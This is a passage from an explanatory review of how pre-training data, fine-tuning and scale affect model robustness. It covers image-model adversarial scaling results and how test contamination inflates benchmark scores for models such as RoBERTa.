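In newer models, some kinds of robustness seem to come from the fine-tuning that follows pre-training. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) tested OLMo 2 models on instructions split into single characters instead of the usual tokens, with the text itself unchanged. Models that had only been pre-trained could not produce coherent answers. Versions fine-tuned to follow instructions did much better, and most of the improvement came from the first stage of fine-tuning, on example answers.

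Varied wording in this later training can also make models less sensitive to how a question is phrased. According to *NeMo Data Designer* (2026), the accuracy of early versions of NVIDIA's Nemotron models varied by up to 15 points between phrasings of the same questions. The developers then generated many interchangeable instructions and used them in 75% of the relevant training prompts, with a standard wording in the rest. In Nemotron 3 Nano, accuracy varied about half as much between phrasings. The underlying problems stayed the same, so this kind of robustness may not require a larger pre-training corpus.

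### Evidence from image models

Researchers have studied the effects of data and model size more thoroughly in image classification. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Vision Models on Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, found that accuracy on new kinds of image improved only when both the model and the dataset were larger. They tested no language models, though people sometimes cite the finding as a general rule.

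Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 image models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They altered the test images in six ways, for example with geometric masks or in different artistic styles. For a model trained on $x$ images, the average attack success rate, in per cent, was roughly

$$\text{ASR} = 55.53 - 3.16\log_{10} x.$$

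Ten times as many images lowered the rate by about 3 points, and in a separate fit, ten times as many parameters lowered it by about 13 points. Larger models also tended to have more training data (a correlation of 0.59), so each figure probably includes some of the other factor's effect.

Data quality also mattered. The most robust model was the largest version of DINOv2, which was trained on a carefully selected collection. Two SigLIP models trained on about 155 times as much data were slightly less robust, although these models also differ from DINOv2 in their training methods. In a fairer comparison between versions of CLIP with the same architecture, the version trained on more data was almost always more robust.

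Findings about image models may not apply to language models. Hendrycks and colleagues note that larger image models tend to lose less accuracy than smaller ones on data from new sources, but the larger language models in their study did not.

### When the corpus contains the test

A larger corpus is more likely to include the test itself, a problem known as contamination. A model that has memorised some of the answers will then look more robust than it is. If it has memorised a share $c$ of the test and has accuracy $a$ on the rest, its observed accuracy is

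$$A_{\text{obs}} = c + (1-c)\,a.$$

If a model's true accuracy is 70%, memorising a tenth of the answers raises its score to 73%. Small leaks can therefore produce the differences of a few points that many comparisons rely on, but larger differences require more memorisation. To get from BERT base's 62.5% on HANS to RoBERTa base's 74.1% by memory alone, a model would have to know the answers to 31% of the test.

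RoBERTa's pre-training corpus is very unlikely to contain examples from HANS, PAWS or ANLI. All three appeared in 2019, and the news in the corpus ends in February of that year. The rest consists of books, Wikipedia and web pages that other researchers had mostly collected earlier. Contamination is therefore a weak explanation for RoBERTa's lead on HANS. It can't explain Warstadt and colleagues' results, because they generated their test sentences from templates after choosing the pre-training text, and the sentences are often absurd ("The lawyer was sinking all canoes").

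Older tests that use public web text are more likely to overlap with the pre-training data. Film and product reviews were online long before RoBERTa, often next to the star ratings that researchers use to derive the right answers, and the web pages in RoBERTa's corpus may include some of them. The robustness gap would widen if a model had memorised the standard examples and narrow if it had memorised the altered or new ones.

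A corpus can also help a model with a new source by containing similar text, even if it contains none of the answers. This may be why RoBERTa, whose corpus included a lot of news, lost no accuracy between questions about CNN articles and questions about *Daily Mail* articles, while BERT large did. This helps anyone who wants to use the model on news, but the benefit may not extend to sources that the corpus doesn't cover.

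Contamination is harder to rule out for newer models, whose corpora cover much of the public web. Removing examples that overlap with the corpus can leave too few for a reliable test, as it did with ANLI. Writing new examples from text more recent than the corpus, as Talman and Chatzikyriakidis did, is more reliable but has to be repeated for each new generation of models.
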